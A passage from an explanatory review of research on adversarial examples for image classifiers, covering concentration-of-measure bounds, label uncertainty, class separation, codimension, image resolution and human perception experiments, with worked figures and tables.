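Euclidean changes are a better test. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a union of five balls that contained 5.1% of the images, and allowing changes of length up to 0.49 raised that share to only 5.8%. For uniform noise, the theorem for the solid cube guarantees that a set with the same initial share would grow to at least 34%.

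The theorem does not apply to photographs because their pixels vary together. In uniform noise with 3,072 coordinates, the average brightness of an image has a standard deviation of only 0.005. Suppose that the average brightness of photographs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12. A change of length 0.49 can shift an image's average brightness by at most 0.009, so a classifier that misclassifies the brightest 5% of photographs would misclassify only 5.8% when an attacker can make changes of that length.

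### Errors that a trained classifier would make

The classifier behind these estimates, as Prescott and colleagues define it, gives the true label to every input outside the half-space and a wrong label to every input inside. They acknowledge that it may not be learnable. No ordinary training method would produce a network that correctly labels every picture except, for example, very bright ones.

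Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two Gaussian classes on either side of a flat boundary. The error region that grows least when expanded lies far out in the tail of one class, where the correct label is obvious. A trained classifier would be more likely to err near the boundary. If each class has standard deviation 1 and its centre is at distance 1 from the boundary, expanding an error region in the far tail by 1 increases its probability from 1% to 7%, while the same expansion of a strip next to the boundary increases it from 1% to 49%.

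To make the estimates more realistic, Zhang and Evans require the error region to contain ambiguous images. They use CIFAR-10H, a collection in which several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's label uncertainty is

1 − (share of people who chose the assigned label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If a picture is labeled "cat", and 70% of people call it a cat and 25% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.55. Uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the assigned label and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. Zhang and Evans found that the images that leading networks misclassify have much higher uncertainty than randomly chosen images.

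They then repeated the search for the set with the smallest expansion, but accepted only sets whose average uncertainty was about as high as in those networks' errors. The estimated limits on CIFAR-10 fell well below the earlier ones for both p = ∞ at 8/255 and p = 2 at 0.5. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may explain more of the remaining vulnerability than concentration does.

Zhang and Evans's limit applies only to classifiers whose errors fall on images as ambiguous as those that existing networks get wrong, so a network with a different pattern of errors could exceed it. The result is therefore better evidence about why current networks fall short of the earlier limits than about what future networks can achieve. It also suggests letting a classifier decline to answer when the label is uncertain, as Zhang and Evans recommend.

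### How far apart the classes are

If a cat picture and a dog picture were nearly identical, any classifier that labeled both correctly would have a boundary close to both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such pairs in four image collections, including Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate.

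| Image collection | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of the same picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases. Apart from these exceptions, every distance is at least three times the usual attack size.

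Yang and colleagues prove that this separation allows a robust classifier. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class that contains the nearest image. Changing an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so its classification stays correct. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or 27 grey levels, more than three times the usual limit of 8 on perturbations.

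This proves that a robust labelling of the collected images exists, but not that anyone can learn a rule that also labels new images correctly. For example, if 60,000 images each have 3,072 uniformly random coordinates and are labelled by coin toss, the nearest two with different labels will almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart, because a large difference in any one of the 3,072 coordinates is enough. These images are much better separated than the photographs in CIFAR-10, and a robust classifier for them exists, but it does no better than chance on new images.

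Building the classifier in the proof also requires knowing every image that each class could contain. With only a training set, the classifier becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a new image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to its own. For example, if a new cat picture is 0.25 from the nearest dog and 0.30 from the nearest cat in the training set, the rule labels it "dog" even though the classes are well separated.

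Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples of images, so very similar images with different labels may exist but be too rare to appear in the test sets. They attribute the shortfall in robustness to training. The most robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and adding dropout to two of them narrowed the gaps and improved both ordinary and robust test accuracy.

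### Directions that leave the data

Photographs of one object differ in a limited number of ways, such as angle and lighting, so they may lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. A k-dimensional surface in an n-dimensional input space has codimension n − k. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that high codimension is a major source of adversarial examples. Training fits the network to points on the surface, but an attacker can move an input off the surface in n − k perpendicular directions, where there is no training data.

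They tested this on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The best boundary is at distance 1 from both circles, whatever the dimension. Networks trained on 1,000 points from each circle became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose to 500. The nearest-neighbour rule correctly classified almost all the altered points that had fooled the networks.

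Training on altered examples does not fully solve the problem, because small balls around the training points fill very little of the space around the surface. If a grid of balls is just dense enough to cover a flat two-dimensional surface in n-dimensional input space, the balls fill at most π/n of the region within one radius of the surface, according to the formula in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. This is 0.1% for n = 3,072.

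In an experiment with two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, networks trained against changes of length 1 still failed under shorter ones, and the changes needed to make them fail became smaller as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped, but the nearest-neighbour rule did better with only 450. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a method guaranteed to be correct only inside balls around its training points can need 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour rule, or about a thousand times as many when k = 20.

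They report that 88% of adversarial changes in codimension 1, and 93% in codimension 500, were within 10° of perpendicular to the circles. The codimension 1 result is informative because only 11% of random directions would be that close to perpendicular. The codimension 500 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than 99.9% of random directions would be that close.

When codimension is high, training can place the boundary badly in many ways, but the boundary doesn't have to be close, since the nearest-neighbour rule stayed robust on the same data. This paper and related ones used synthetic data and small image collections, as *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* notes, so it is uncertain how much high codimension matters for photographs.

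Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's test on real images used MNIST. At a change of 0.5 per pixel, the nearest-neighbour rule was still 78% accurate, while an adversarially trained network fell to 0%. However, the attack had targeted the network, and an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour rule did fool that rule.

### Whether more pixels make networks easier to fool

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues argued in *First-Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) that larger images make networks more vulnerable. They proved that in many standard designs with random weights, the sum of the absolute slopes of the training loss with respect to the pixels grows as √n. The flat-boundary formula then implies that the change needed in each pixel shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate that De Palma and colleagues found for random networks. In their experiments, the effect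 of image size remained after ordinary and adversarial training, though stronger regularisation reduced it.

Shafahi and colleagues disputed that the number of pixels determines how close the boundary is. Besides their theorem about repeated pixels, they compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. The inputs have almost the same number of coordinates, 3,072 and 3,136, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool. Enlarging digits adds no detail, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when extra pixels carry new information.

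In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) therefore started with large photographs and shrank them to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks on three tasks: identifying vegetable seeds, identifying dishes of food, and telling which of ten image generators had made a picture. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each image that would fool it, and recorded the size of change that was enough for 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

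They report mean squared changes per coordinate. The table converts these to Euclidean lengths and to root-mean-square changes in grey levels, using the most robust network for each task and size.

| Task | 64 by 64 pixels | 400 by 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | length 2.9, 6.6 levels | length 4.6, 1.7 levels |
| Food | length 2.0, 4.5 levels | length 5.2, 1.9 levels |
| Image generators | length 0.9, 2.1 levels | length 1.2, 0.4 levels |

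Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of dimensions grows. That is true of the change per pixel, which fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8. The Euclidean distance grew in all three tasks, but more slowly than the Euclidean length of the images, which increases about 6.25 times between these two sizes.

The change per pixel does not have to shrink as images gain pixels. The best seed classifier for 64 by 64 images could be applied to 256 by 256 images by first averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels. The smallest change that shifts a block's average by a given amount alters all sixteen pixels equally. The change per pixel would therefore stay the same, and the Euclidean distance would be four times as large, about 11 instead of 2.9. The best network trained on 256 by 256 images had a distance of only 3.8. The averaging classifier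 would not use the extra detail, so its accuracy would be roughly that of the smaller network. The change per pixel therefore shrinks because of how networks learn to use that detail.

The training procedure may explain part of the trend. Adversarial training used at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had that Euclidean length, as is usual for this attack, no training example moved more than 2. A change of length 2 averages 4.6 grey levels per coordinate at 64 by 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400 by 400, so the networks for higher resolutions trained against much fainter changes.

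Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether the images satisfy the assumptions of the isoperimetric theorems. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and measured the box's volume. The typical side of the box was about 0.45 for the seed images at 32 by 32 pixels and about 0.05 at 96 by 96. The volume is this length raised to the power n, so it is extremely small in both cases.

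With classes this compact, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for uneven distributions guarantees nothing about perturbations of realistic size. For the seed images at 32 by 32 pixels, the guarantee would apply only once the root-mean-square change reached about half of the full brightness range. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Pal and colleagues that robust classification is impossible unless at least one class occupies such an exponentially small volume. Pal and colleagues also show that robustness is achievable when this condition holds and the classes are well separated.

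The box volumes are rough estimates. Each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand original pictures, and the researchers added rotated, cropped and filtered copies to reach at least 30,000 per class. More varied originals would probably make the boxes larger. But neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are usually almost equal, so the boxes should become thinner as the resolution rises.

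Forcing a network to give one particular wrong answer required only moderately more change than forcing any wrong answer. For 400 by 400 images, the mean squared change, averaged over target classes, was 2.2 to 3.9 times as large, so the Euclidean length was 1.5 to 2 times as large. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change needed becomes negligible as n grows, but their proof assumes that the classes spread over the cube, and their own measurements contradict this assumption.

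### How small a change alters human judgement

People can recognise photographs with very many pixels, so their performance is a useful comparison for what a classifier might achieve. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes when the pictures contained changes of up to 32 grey levels per coordinate, designed to fool many networks at once.

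Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels. Human judgement therefore responds to very small changes, but the boundary need not be close, because people had to choose one of the two pictures even if neither looked like a cat.

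Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) came closer to measuring a distance in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They altered 224 by 224 pixel images with changes of Euclidean length up to 30, briefly showed people the results, and asked them to name the category. Changes computed with adversarially trained networks often made people name a different category, while changes of the same size computed with ordinary networks had little effect. A length of 30 is a root-mean-square change of about 20 grey levels, and is ten times the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0.

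These experiments, like any attack, give only upper bounds on the distance. Researchers cannot compute gradients through a person's visual system, so they use a network as a substitute, and a better substitute might lead them to smaller changes that work. The difference between the results from ordinary and adversarially trained networks shows how much the choice of substitute matters.

Human performance is good evidence that photographs do not force the boundary to be as close to them as it is in ordinary networks. People with time to look can correctly name most photographs after changes that fool those networks almost every time. But the comparison is partly circular, because human judgement also defines the true labels.

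Robustness test results also become harder to interpret as the changes to the inputs grow. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked the nearest-neighbour rule on MNIST, some of the altered digits began to look like other digits. One altered 0 would look like an 8 to most people, but the adversarially trained network still classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence, which a standard robustness test would count as a success.
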